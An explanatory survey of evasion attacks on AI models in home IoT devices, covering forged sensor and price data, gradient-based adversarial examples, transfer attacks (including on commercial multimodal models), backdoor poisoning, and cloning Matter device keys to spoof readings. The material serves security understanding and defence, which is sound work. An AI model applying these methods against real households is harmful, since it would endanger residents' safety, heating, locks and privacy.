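# Attacks on consumer IoT devices that manipulate the input to an AI model's predictions

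## How a home device turns input into a prediction, and where input can be altered

A consumer Internet of Things (IoT) device is a household product that senses or acts on the physical world and exchanges data over a network. Examples include thermostats, electricity meters, fitness bands, voice assistants and doorbell cameras. Many of these devices feed their measurements to an AI model, which estimates something no sensor measures directly, such as whether the person wearing a fitness band has just fallen. The device then acts on the estimate. Someone who changes the measurements can therefore change what the device does without breaking into the model, and often without knowing much about it. Security researchers call this an evasion attack, meaning one that alters the input to a trained model but not the model itself or its training data.

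A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers, usually by comparing the model's outputs with known answers and adjusting the parameters to reduce the errors. Inference means using the trained model to make a prediction from new input. A prediction can be about the present, such as "this is a cat". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise distinguishes a training stage from a deployment stage. It also separates classification, where the output is one of a fixed set of labels, from regression, where the output is a number on a continuous scale. In the home, a camera that sorts shapes into "person" and "animal" performs classification, and a heating controller that forecasts a temperature performs regression.

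Inference can happen in several places. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes three layers in *Security threat analysis for artificial intelligence of things on devices* (2025). The device has little computing power and gives only simple local responses, as when a smart lock checks a fingerprint and opens. A nearby gateway can filter and combine data from many devices. Remote data centres train the large models and send smaller versions to the home. According to ITU, a model shrunk to fit on a cheap chip has fewer parameters, which may make it easier to fool with carefully crafted input.

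### One prediction, from the fall to the phone call

A wristband that detects falls, for example, contains an accelerometer, a microscopic weight on springs. When the wearer trips and hits the floor, the arm stops abruptly and the weight shifts. A circuit turns the shift into a voltage. A converter samples the voltage along three axes, perhaps fifty times a second, and stores each sample as a number, so three seconds of movement become 450 numbers (these figures are illustrative). The band sends the numbers to a phone, which may forward them to the manufacturer's servers.

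The data path consists of the links and services that carry sensor readings. In many homes, it also carries values that don't come from sensors in the house, such as electricity prices or a weather forecast.

Software then reduces the 450 numbers to a few features, which are quantities chosen to help distinguish one event from another, such as the height of the sharpest peak and the length of the stillness after it. (Some neural networks take the raw numbers and form their own features during training.) The model combines the features into an output, here a probability of 0.93 that the wearer fell. Finally, software compares this output with a threshold of 0.8 and, because the probability is higher, calls a relative.

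Written as one expression, the chain is

$$y = f_\theta(\varphi(d(s(w))))$$

where $w$ is what happens in the room, $s$ the sensor with its converter, $d$ the data path, $\varphi$ the extraction of features, $f$ the model and $\theta$ its parameters. The output $y$ depends on the room only through the numbers that come out of $d$. If two quite different events produce the same numbers, the model gives the same output for both, and no improvement to $f$ alone can separate them. Much of the difficulty in defending these devices goes back to this.

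### The scene, the sensor and the data path

An attacker can step in at $w$, at $s$ or at $d$, and the access required is different each time.

Altering the scene means changing what is physically there. For example, an attacker might shake the wristband hard and then lay it still, or hold a printed face up to a camera. The sensor and everything behind it work properly. The attacker has to be present, or get an object into the sensor's range, but needs no password and sometimes no technical skill. Vassilev and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, in which printed spectacle frames made a face recognition system miss the wearer or mistake the wearer for somebody else. They also note that such a design has to work despite distortion from distance, viewing angle, lighting and the camera's own limits.

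An attack at the sensor corrupts the measurement without changing the scene. Many components respond to physical signals they were not designed to measure, called out-of-band signals. Well-known examples are ultrasound and laser light aimed at a microphone. ITU gives an example from the power grid, in which a strong magnetic field disturbs a current sensor's readings, a model misjudges the electrical load, and the system wrongly cuts the power. The attacker needs suitable equipment and a way for the signal to reach the component, which usually means being close by or having a clear line of sight, but again needs no account or network connection.

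The data path is the only one of the three places to alter input where the attacker's distance from the device hardly matters. The attacker changes the numbers after the sensor has produced them, or supplies a false price or forecast from outside. This requires access to the network, a working login, or control of a service that the device relies on. According to ITU, the usual openings are default passwords, outdated protocols, unencrypted traffic, and "man-in-the-middle" attacks, in which an intruder intercepts and alters the traffic between two machines. Sound encryption keeps most outsiders out of the data path, but it doesn't prevent tampering with the scene or the sensor, because the device then encrypts a measurement that is already false.

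A product's design affects which parts are exposed to attack. A lock that checks fingerprints on its own chip has almost no data path to attack, but its sensor is on the outside of the front door, where an attacker can reach it.

An attacker who installs malicious software on the device can write any output directly and has no reason to alter the input, so that case belongs to ordinary computer security.

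### What remains after the input is clean again

A poisoning attack corrupts the data a model learns from, which changes the model itself. In the expression above, evasion temporarily changes $w$, $s$ or $d$, while poisoning changes $\theta$. In practice, the two can be told apart once clean input returns. The model handles genuine readings as it did before an evasion attack, but after poisoning it keeps making errors on them until someone retrains or replaces it.

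The test's results need careful interpretation. An evasion attack lasts as long as the input is altered, and a sticker in a camera's field of view can stay for months. The consequences can last even longer, for example if a door opens for the wrong person. The test can also miss a kind of poisoning called a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to respond wrongly to a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and correctly to everything else. Clean input doesn't contain the trigger, so the compromised model still gives correct output.

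A device that keeps learning from the input it receives is a harder case. *3. Development-time threats*, part of the AI security guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), points out that continuous training on data from live operation exposes that data to poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues report a version of this from industrial plants, where operators often retrain their attack detectors on recent sensor data because the normal signals drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining, so that the detector learns to accept them and later misses the real attack.

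Home products that learn a household's habits raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a fitness band keeps a running estimate $b$ of the wearer's resting heart rate and updates it with each new reading $r$:

$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,b + 0.1\,r$$

One false reading that is 40 beats too high raises the estimate by 4 beats. After seven clean readings, the error is still about 1.9 beats. A single false value therefore acts as evasion on the day and as mild, fading poisoning afterwards. An attacker who keeps sending false readings can hold the estimate at any value they choose. The owner of a device of this kind may have to reset what it has learned as well as restore clean input.

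### Goals, knowledge and access

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong output, such as a voice assistant registering "lights on" as "unlock the door", and untargeted if any wrong output will do. OWASP's *2. Input threats* adds that the distinction disappears for a yes-or-no model, where only one wrong answer is possible. Many home devices use such models, for example to detect falls or motion.

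Attackers vary in how much they know about a system. In a white-box attack they know its internals, and in a black-box attack they don't. Black-box attackers usually make up for this with trial and error, submitting inputs and watching the outputs. OWASP estimates that an attack typically takes thousands of attempts without inside knowledge and roughly a tenth of that with full knowledge, but Vassilev and colleagues write that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. Either number of attempts could be hard to make on someone else's doorbell. But household devices are mass-produced, so an attacker can buy the same product, experiment on it at home and use only the finished attack on the target. This is a form of transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares the input on a similar model. OWASP counts transfer attacks as needing no attempts on the target.

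Real attackers often use simple methods that require no mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues cite a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, whose creators had relied on cropping, masking and blurring. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, using methods that included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Neither system is a home device, but both cases suggest that crude input is a more likely threat to a household than a perturbation computed from the model's parameters.

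The main difference between a home and the settings that security researchers usually have in mind is who has access. A stranger on the internet can reach only the data path. A neighbour may be able to send a signal through a window or a wall. A member of the household, the most likely insider, can walk through the scene at any hour, leave something beside a sensor, use the Wi-Fi password, and log in to the app, often as its administrator. A former partner whose login still works keeps the same access to the data path. Such a person may know nothing about machine learning, which makes the attack black-box by any definition, but has watched for months how the device responds. OWASP recommends restricting who may use a model as a basic safeguard, but acknowledges that an insider or a legitimately authorised user can still misuse their access.

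### How the official taxonomies define these attacks

Most people in the field refer to definitions published by NIST, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and OWASP. NIST's current edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025 and has since been corrected but not replaced. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) is the main European reference for attack types. OWASP updates its guide continuously.

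| | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | ETSI | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input at inference | Evasion: samples whose classification the attacker can change, often with minimal alteration | "Input attack and evasion", a heading separate from poisoning | Evasion: crafted input that misleads a system into doing its task wrongly |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box, gray-box, black-box | Full, partial, zero knowledge | Perfect, partial, zero knowledge |
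| Backdoors | A form of poisoning | A separate type, which needs action in training and in use | Planting one is poisoning; presenting the trigger is evasion |
| Training data that is bad by accident | Outside the definition | Also "poisoned" | Outside the scope of security |

The ETSI and NIST scales of attacker knowledge are similar, but they have different minimums. ETSI assumes that even a zero-knowledge attacker knows the system's inputs and outputs, while Vassilev and colleagues, in the NIST scale, allow for a black-box attacker with no knowledge at all. Someone in another country who tampers with a price feed and never learns how the heating responded fits the NIST definition but knows too little to be on ETSI's scale.

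They also disagree about what an attack damages. Vassilev and colleagues say evasion violates integrity because the system produces wrong outputs that suit the attacker. In its account of how to test models, ETSI lists adversarial samples under availability because it considers a function that fails its specification unavailable to the user. ETSI also counts samples that arise naturally, without an attacker. It has since issued a standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* says the AI-specific risks behind the standard include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, which is the planting of instructions in content that a language model will read. OWASP treats prompt injection as separate from evasion because the attacker supplies instructions where the system expects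 data.

For home devices, the most awkward question is how closely an altered input must resemble the original to count as an "adversarial example". The term comes from image recognition, where an attacker changes a real picture so slightly that a person still sees the right thing. Vassilev and colleagues require this similarity in their main text, but their glossary definition includes any modified sample that makes the model misbehave. Their real-world examples, which include masks and wigs, fit the broader glossary definition.

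A false temperature or a replayed motion signal is better described as a forged reading than as an adversarial example, because it often has no original input that it must stay close to. A forged reading looks like a genuine record of an event or value that did not occur. The difference matters for defence because a person can usually spot the model's mistake on an adversarial example, but will make the same mistake as the model if they see only the forged reading.

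## Why altered input changes a model's output: a smart thermostat worked through

Home heating is a convenient first example because a heating model can be small enough to work through by hand. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Squid, a research system that ran in ten English households for seven weeks in early 2023. Each household had a motorised radiator valve and a tablet with a web application. Squid chose the setpoint, the temperature a heating system tries to maintain, and its model had one input, the current price of energy.

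The design suits a dynamic tariff, where the price changes every half hour. A household on such a tariff saves money by letting a room cool slightly while energy is expensive, but few people would adjust a radiator 48 times a day. Squid made the adjustments for them, using preferences it had learned from their earlier changes. Commercial thermostats from Nest and ecobee also learn setpoints, but their makers keep the methods secret, so the researchers used a published method from SmartThermo, an earlier academic system.

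### From price to setpoint

The method is Bayesian linear regression. It fits a straight line relating price to setpoint, keeps track of how uncertain the line's height and slope still are, and shifts the line a little whenever a resident changes the temperature by hand. Before anyone has changed anything, the line is

$$\text{setpoint} = 22 - 0.245 \times \text{price}$$

with the setpoint in degrees Celsius and the price in pence per kilowatt-hour. The 22 stands for the temperature the household would choose if energy were free. The 0.245 is its price sensitivity: each extra penny lowers the target by about a quarter of a degree. The valve accepts only half-degree steps between 7 and 30 °C, so Squid rounds the result and cuts it off at those limits. (It keeps five such lines, for mornings, weekdays, evenings, nights and weekends, and all five start out the same.)

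The researchers replayed the 2019 London prices from Octopus Energy's Agile tariff, which ran from 1.4p to 35p and averaged 12.5p. They used historical prices because in early 2023, during the energy crisis, the tariff rarely fell below its 35p cap, which would have left the model little to respond to.

### Tripling the price

For the evasion attack, McAreavey and colleagues tripled the price for five hours in every household at once. Slides from the same project, *Cyber Hygiene in AI-enabled domestic life* (Loukas, 2023), place the tampering in the central price database. The attack therefore targeted the data path and left the valve, the thermometer and the model untouched.

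At the average price of 12.5p, the default line gives 22 − 3.06 = 18.94, which rounds to 19.0 °C. At the tripled price of 37.5p, it gives 22 − 9.19 = 12.81, which rounds to 13.0 °C. The table repeats the calculation for other prices.

| True price | Setpoint at the true price | False price | Setpoint at the false price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4p | 21.5 °C | 4.2p | 21.0 °C |
| 11p | 19.5 °C | 33p | 14.0 °C |
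| 12.5p | 19.0 °C | 37.5p | 13.0 °C |
| 35p | 13.5 °C | 105p | 7.0 °C |

Before rounding, the attack lowers the setpoint by 0.49 degrees for every penny of the true price, so it has little effect when energy is cheap. Once the true price passes about 20p, the target drops to the valve's minimum of 7 °C. The attacker doesn't need to know the 22 or the 0.245, only that this kind of system turns the heating down when the price goes up. An attacker could also turn the heating up by faking a low price. If the true price were 35p and the false one zero, Squid would heat the room to 22 °C at the most expensive time of day.

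Each setpoint in the right-hand column is the correct response to the price that Squid received. Loukas labels this case "correct model fails" and uses "incorrect model created" for the project's poisoning attacks, which injected false temperature adjustments. One resident who detected the attack had doubts at first because such a low setpoint was logical at such a high price.

According to McAreavey and colleagues, the effects of the price attack lasted only as long as the attack itself. But a resident who adjusts the temperature during the attack can turn a temporary evasion attack into lasting damage to the model, because Squid trains on every manual adjustment, paired with the price at that moment. Suppose a resident gets cold and sets the temperature to 20 °C while the false price is 37.5p. A point at such a high price strongly affects the slope of the fitted line. For a profile with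 no earlier adjustments, the published update formulas cut the price sensitivity from 0.245 to about 0.09. When the true prices return, that profile heats to 21.0 °C at 12.5p, up from 19.0 °C before the adjustment. The same adjustment made at the true price would have raised it only to 19.5 °C.

### Small changes to many inputs

The attacker had only one input to change, so they had to change it a lot. Lowering the target by six degrees meant adding 25p to the price, which anyone who looked at the price could have noticed. Cameras and microphones supply thousands of numbers for each prediction, which makes a much less visible attack possible.

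Consider a model that computes a score by multiplying each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results, then compares the score with a threshold. If the attacker may change each input by at most $e$, the best choice is to raise every input with a positive weight by $e$ and lower every input with a negative weight by $e$. All the contributions then push the same way, and the largest possible shift in the score is

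$$\Delta = e \times (|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

With 1,000 weights of 0.01 and a limit of $e = 0.1$, changing one input moves the score by only 0.001, but changing all of them together moves it by 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 1.0. That is enough to push the score below the threshold if it was 0.6 above. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.03. This is why a model can work well despite ordinary sensor noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes deliberately.

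Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this account, usually called the linear explanation, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The limit on how much each input can change stays the same however many inputs there are, while the possible shift in the score grows with their number. They tested this on a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images altered in this way, with each pixel changed by up to a quarter of its range. The pattern of changes didn't look related to a 3 or a 7.

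### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, because its response to one pixel depends on the others. For any particular input, however, it's possible to calculate how much the network's error would rise if each number in the input rose slightly. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. Training uses a similar calculation, but there it adjusts the parameters to make the error smaller. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the error larger:

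$$x' = x + e \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t))$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $t$ the right answer, $J$ the network's error and $\theta$ its parameters. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every input moves up or down by $e$. This gives exactly the best attack on the linear model above and a good approximation of the best attack on a neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step like this to make a digit-recognition network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In another demonstration, they changed an image network's answer by moving each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Later attacks usually take many small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and bring the input back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

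The idea is older than its use on neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces it to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters with a few well-chosen changes that left the message readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They also pointed out that an attacker should go further past the threshold than necessary, because the defender could otherwise undo the attack by moving the threshold slightly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and got an image network to label a series of different pictures "ostrich" with changes that were hard to see.

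Researchers still don't agree on why neural networks are so easy to fool. The linear explanation's central assumption is that a network behaves linearly between an image and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found more bends in the attack direction than in a random one. The gradient step works even though this result casts doubt on the theory behind it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) states that there is "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism" and proposes another cause.

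Superposition means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Three concepts in two dimensions can all be at most 120 degrees apart. Adding one unit of "vehicle" then lowers the network's reading for "person" by half a unit, though nothing about the person has changed. On ordinary input this interference stays small because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can create combinations that don't occur naturally. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could calculate the best attack from these overlaps. Attacks found by gradient search closely matched the calculated ones, with a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 means identical. They present superposition as sufficient but not necessary to cause the weakness, so other causes may well contribute.

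### Attacks prepared on another model

Calculating a gradient requires the model's parameters, which a stranger attacking someone's doorbell camera doesn't have. A transfer attack avoids this requirement by preparing the input on a similar model. In the procedure Biggio and colleagues described, the attacker collects data like the target's, labels it with the target's outputs if they are available, trains a substitute model on it and attacks the substitute.

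Szegedy and colleagues measured the effect on small digit-recognition networks. A second network, with a different number of units, misclassified 20.3% of the images altered for the first, while the first misclassified only 6.6% of those altered for the second. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either network, so even the lower figure reflects something the two models had in common.

In more recent studies, an attack's success also depends heavily on the pair of models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), images prepared with a standard method on four convolutional networks, a common type for vision, fooled those networks more than 99% of the time. The same images fooled four networks with other architectures between 32% and 68% of the time. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared 60 detectors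 in every pairing and found that transfer increased when two models shared a core network or training data. An attack that fails from one substitute may succeed from another, so a manufacturer can't show that a model is secure by keeping its details secret.

Work by Stevinson and colleagues suggests that attacks transfer between models because the models arrange concepts in similar ways internally. When they made these arrangements more alike in their small networks, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98%. An attacker who buys the same product as the target may have an identical model rather than a substitute, although extracting its parameters from the chip may still be difficult.

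A model's size doesn't clearly protect it from these attacks. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) examined models for very small devices, which store their parameters as 8-bit integers to save memory. The attack built a substitute model, used it to alter images by at most 8/255 (about 3%) of the pixel range, and then transferred them to the real hardware, where the attack was effective on two standard benchmarks. For large models, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% against five commercial models that accept images, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Rates like this depend on how researchers define success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) counted only results above a similarity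 score of 0.8, and its method then succeeded 54.3% of the time against GPT-4o but 17.7% against the newer GPT-5.4. Such attacks could therefore work against a home service that sends camera pictures to a large commercial model, but an attacker can't count on success with any one image.

### A mistaken model or a false record

Squid's false price and an altered photograph both produce a harmful output, but for different reasons. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, give definitions that make the difference precise. They worked on Wi-Fi signals that reveal movement and breathing, but their description applies to any sensor. Like the earlier expression for the wristband, their chain runs from the event to the prediction:

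$$X \to Y \to M \to F \to \hat{X}$$

Here $X$ is the event, $Y$ the signal that reaches the sensor, $M$ the measurement, $F$ the features and $\hat{X}$ the event the model infers. The attacker wants the system to infer a target event that isn't happening.

With a physical adversarial example, the measurement stays close to that of the real event, and the attack succeeds because the last step of the chain makes an error. Kortz and colleagues contrast this with a "physical deepfake", in which the attacker manipulates the surroundings until the measurement matches that of the target event. The match counts as successful if

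$$D(M_{\text{false}}, M_{\text{target}}) \le \delta$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance and the tolerance $\delta$ depends on how precisely the sensor measures. Within that tolerance the false measurement is as good as a genuine one, and in their words it "deceives even an ideal inference function". A physical deepfake is therefore one kind of forged reading. Squid's false price is another, though it needed no physical manipulation, because someone can simply write a number into a database. A false 33p is identical to a genuine 33p, so the distance is zero.

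Retraining can make an image classifier more resistant to adversarial examples, but it would not help Squid detect a false price. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples along with ordinary images, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%. The altered images still contained the information needed to classify them, so the network could learn to do so correctly more often. If Squid's developers trained it to keep the room at 19.5 °C when the price reads 33p, it would resist the attack but also ignore every genuine 33p price, which defeats the purpose of the system. Only information from outside the reading, such as a second source for the price, can show that the reading is false.

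Some attacks fall between these two cases. Kortz and colleagues distinguish three levels of success, in which the attacker reproduces only the model's final output, the features as well, or the whole measurement. Someone who shakes a fall-detecting wristband and lays it down might reproduce the sharp peak and the stillness that the software extracts, while the full record of the movement looks nothing like a fall. A better model that used the full record could reject it. Biggio and colleagues allowed for a similar gradation in their attack on PDF detectors by adding a term that favoured altered files with features similar to those of known harmless files. The more weight this term has, the less the attack relies on the model making an error on files unlike those it was trained on.

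Whether a forgery is perfect also depends on how much of the record somebody examines. Squid's false 37.5p is above the Agile tariff's cap of 35p, so a range check would reject it. A false 33p would pass, as would any tripled price that started below about 11.7p. But five hours of tripled prices make ten half-hourly values, and a threefold jump at the start and a threefold drop at the end may look odd even if every value is below the cap. Prices copied from a genuinely expensive day would contain no such jump, though the joins with the true prices on either side could still reveal the forgery.

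## False readings and false data sent to the model

An attacker can change a thermometer's correct reading on its way to the heating system, for example at the hub that connects the home's devices or on the manufacturer's servers. The heating then responds to a false temperature.

An attacker can forge readings from a hallway motion sensor to mislead a model that predicts whether anyone is home. They can replace the readings, so that the model receives "no motion" while somebody walks past. They can delay a true report by an hour, which makes the house look occupied after everyone has left. They can also replay last Tuesday's readings, which look genuine because the sensor did record them. Alternatively, the attacker can perturb the data by adding small amounts to many readings. Choosing those amounts well takes the kind of calculation described in the previous section.

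The model cannot detect false data by itself, because it receives a list of values such as 19.5, 19.5, 19.4 that doesn't show which machine wrote them. Software usually checks the format of a message before the model receives the data, for example that a temperature is a number in the expected unit with a time attached. The software can also verify the sender through message authentication, but a compromised device sends false readings under its own valid identity.

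### How many homes one intrusion reaches

| What the attacker controls | What they can alter | Homes reached |
|---|---|---|
| One device | That device's readings | One |
| The hub | Readings from every device connected to it | One |
| A cloud account | Whatever the service lets the account holder change, such as the home's location, which determines the weather forecast it uses | Usually one, but several if a landlord or relative manages other homes from the same account |
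| An outside data provider | The prices, forecasts or other data it supplies | Every home whose devices use that data |

The attack on Squid's price database belongs in the last row, since it reached all ten households at once. Attackers can exploit weather data in a similar way. *Stealthy Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Non-intrusive Load Monitoring Models* (Wang and Srikantha, 2021) cites earlier work that raised or lowered forecasts of electricity demand by altering only the weather data.

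Their own attack concerned smart meter data, which an intruder might alter in the meter, the communications network or the utility's storage. In their example, a utility expects to cut peak demand by 100 kW by switching off furnaces. If its model wrongly reports that those furnaces are already off, the utility can't count on them for the cut. They assume elsewhere that each furnace uses 600 watts, so a 100 kW cut would involve about 167 homes. Breaking into that many meters separately would be slow unless they shared a flaw that the attacker could exploit remotely, whereas the utility's storage holds all their readings in one place.

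### A trusted copy of a household device

Matter is an open standard, supported by Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung, that lets smart-home products from different manufacturers work together. It encrypts messages and requires devices to prove their identity, so an outsider on the Wi-Fi network can't simply send a false temperature. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (Nino, Minning and Guan, 2026) describes how someone who has spent time alone in the home can get around these protections.

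They assume a technically skilled attacker with a particular interest in the household, such as a controlling partner, a landlord, a short-term guest or someone posing as a repair worker. While in the home, this person copies secret keys from the memory of a device or of the controller, the hub that manages the other devices. They also leave a small device of their own on or near the property.

Matter devices use those keys to establish trust. When a new product joins, the controller checks that it is certified and issues it a certificate signed with the home's root key. From then on, other devices recognise the product by its certificate and the matching private key. A replica with copies of both has the same identity as the original, so the controller can't tell them apart. An attacker who also has the root key can sign certificates for copies of products that the household buys later.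 In the researchers' tests, certificates were valid for more than ten years by default.

The researchers tried this in a simulated smart home with an open-source controller, a commercial controller, a commercial smart plug and bulb, and development boards programmed as a light, a switch and a lock. Extracting the plug's memory took about 20 minutes, and finding the keys in it took less than five more. Both controllers kept the root key unencrypted. The researchers read the open-source controller's working memory with software they had installed on it, which was less realistic because a visitor would need to carry out a physical attack.

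With the copied keys, replicas of the plug, the light, the switch and the lock joined the network and sent false data to the controller. A replica could send invented sensor readings or status reports, so a lock could appear closed when it was open. But when the original and the replica were both running, the controller seemed to use one or the other at random, and a resident might notice that the real device had stopped responding. The researchers solved this by placing the replica between the controller and the original to relay or change their messages. The average time for a command and its response rose from 9.4 milliseconds to 18.4 when the replica only relayed messages, and to 19.6 when it altered them, a delay too short for anyone to notice.

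The experiment shows that false readings can reach a controller under a trusted identity. It doesn't test a learned model, because nothing in the simulated home made predictions from the false data. This gap matters less for forged readings, since a model will process a perfect forgery as it would a real reading. An attack that depends on small, calculated changes must also cause a particular model to make an error, and the evidence for that comes from separate studies.

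### Appliance recognition from smart-meter data

A smart meter measures a home's total electricity use. Appliance recognition (non-intrusive load monitoring) estimates from that total which appliances are running and how much each one uses. Energy advice and automatic load control can depend on these estimates. Most of the attacks described here use recordings from UK-DALE, a public dataset from five British homes, or REDD, which covers six American homes.

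Bousbiat, Himeur and colleagues (2023), in *On the Sensitivity of Deep Load Disaggregation to Adversarial Attacks*, used the single gradient step from the previous section in a white-box attack on two common neural networks. Both networks take a stretch of total power readings as input. Seq2Point estimates an appliance's use at the middle of that stretch, while Seq2Seq estimates it throughout. The table gives the average error in watts for three of the four appliances tested.

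| Model and appliance | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Point, washing machine | 12.4 | 14.2 | 126.6 | 153.9 |
| Seq2Point, fridge | 15.0 | 26.4 | 39.3 | 43.0 |
| Seq2Point, kettle | 5.4 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 15.4 |
| Seq2Seq, washing machine | 12.9 | 13.2 | 51.6 | 71.4 |
| Seq2Seq, fridge | 17.6 | 17.3 | 29.6 | 36.2 |
| Seq2Seq, kettle | 6.3 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 9.2 |

The smallest change had little effect except on Seq2Point's estimate for the fridge. At ε = 0.10, Seq2Point also became much worse at telling whether an appliance was on. Its average F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.75 on clean data to 0.53, while Seq2Seq's fell only from 0.74 to 0.70.

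These values of ε are hard to compare between studies, because ε is a multiplier and Bousbiat and colleagues don't convert it to watts. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Non-intrusive Load Monitoring Privacy Invasion*, used the same gradient step at a nominal size of 0.1, also on a Seq2Seq network and a UK-DALE washing machine. They measured an error of 28 watts, compared with 52 in the earlier study. The two teams used different test homes and recording intervals.

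He and colleagues developed a stronger attack to protect residents from companies or eavesdroppers who might infer their habits. Again at size 0.1 and with full knowledge of the model, it raised the average error from 24 to 175 watts on REDD and from 16 to 137 watts on UK-DALE. One appliance accounts for most of each increase. Excluding the microwave, the attack raised the REDD average from 23 to 37 watts. Excluding the washing machine, it raised the UK-DALE average from 19 to 41 watts. He and colleagues also designed a version whose changes add up to zero over each stretch of readings, which keeps the electricity bill correct, but the figures above are for the version without that limit.

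Earlier studies showed that an attacker doesn't need the model's parameters. Wang and Srikantha targeted a network that uses 60 one-minute power readings to predict which appliances are on in the last minute. Starting from five invented power records, they queried it 1,210 times and trained a substitute that agreed with it 93% of the time. With data from 25 homes instead of one, agreement was 84% after 2,816 queries. They cite a Canadian utility's app that allowed one query a minute. At that rate, 2,000 queries would take about 33 hours.

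Wang and Srikantha then used the substitute model to disguise whether a furnace was running, changing each reading by at most 30%. At the loosest setting, 38% of attempts fooled the substitute, and the reported rate of transfer to the real model was 61%. If the 61% counts only attempts that had fooled the substitute, about 24% of all attempts succeeded against the real model. Hiding a running furnace was easier than making one appear to run when it was off. The claimed cost to the household, $99.72 a month for a 600-watt furnace, is less convincing, because at the prices they list, running such a furnace day and night would cost about $60 in 30 days. Both figures also cover the furnace's entire running cost rather than the increase caused by the attack.

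A year later, Singh and Sikdar, in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack for Deep Learning Classifiers in IoT Applications*, eliminated most of the queries. They trained their substitute models on 20% of the available UK-DALE training data and the target models on the other 80%. Without any queries, between 30% and 46% of the altered records fooled the target, depending on the appliance. With up to four queries per record, 56% to 74% did. Singh and Sikdar didn't report the size of the changes in watts. Their attacker had a considerable advantage because the substitutes' training data came from the same collection of homes as the target's.

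### Activity recognition from motion sensors

Wearables and phones classify accelerometer and gyroscope data to distinguish walking from sitting, or to recognise their owner's gait. In late 2025, Chathoth and Lee trained a second neural network to produce a different small change for each stretch of movement data (*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*). The title calls this a backdoor attack, but it is an evasion attack because they never alter the classifier or its training.

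The tests used two activity datasets, MotionSense and UCI, and one gait-recognition dataset. The attack produced the chosen wrong answer for 98%, 97% and 91% of inputs, and changed the original values by an average of 17%, 26% and 12%. Larger random changes succeeded 20%, 67% and 7% of the time. Retraining the gait classifier on altered data helped against the original attack network, but a newly trained attack network still succeeded 87% of the time.

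These results assume the attacker has the classifier's own training data. Chathoth and Lee also ran the attack with separate data, which is more realistic. Success against the activity models stayed above 94%, but the changes had to be much larger. On UCI, the average change rose from 0.09 to at least 0.56 in the units of the data. Random changes averaging 0.5 had already fooled that model two times out of three. Success against gait recognition fell to 81% with the largest separate dataset and 54% with the smallest.

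It's also unclear whether this is truly a black-box attack. The training method passes the classifier's errors back to the attack network, which normally requires gradients from inside the classifier. Chathoth and Lee don't explain how an attacker would obtain those gradients from a service that returns only a label.

Differences between people and devices also make these attacks harder. *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2024) examines whether attacks on activity recognition carry over to other models, wearers, positions on the body and datasets. Attacks meant to cause any wrong answer usually transferred well, but those meant to cause a particular answer succeeded between 0% and 80% of the time, and transfer fell sharply as the two systems' data became less alike. An attack developed using a wristband on the attacker's own arm may therefore work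 poorly on someone else's.

### Editing a stored record and editing a live stream

All the meter and wearable attacks above altered recorded data, which lets an attacker see later readings before changing earlier ones. This isn't possible on a live stream, because the earlier readings have already been sent by the time the later ones exist.

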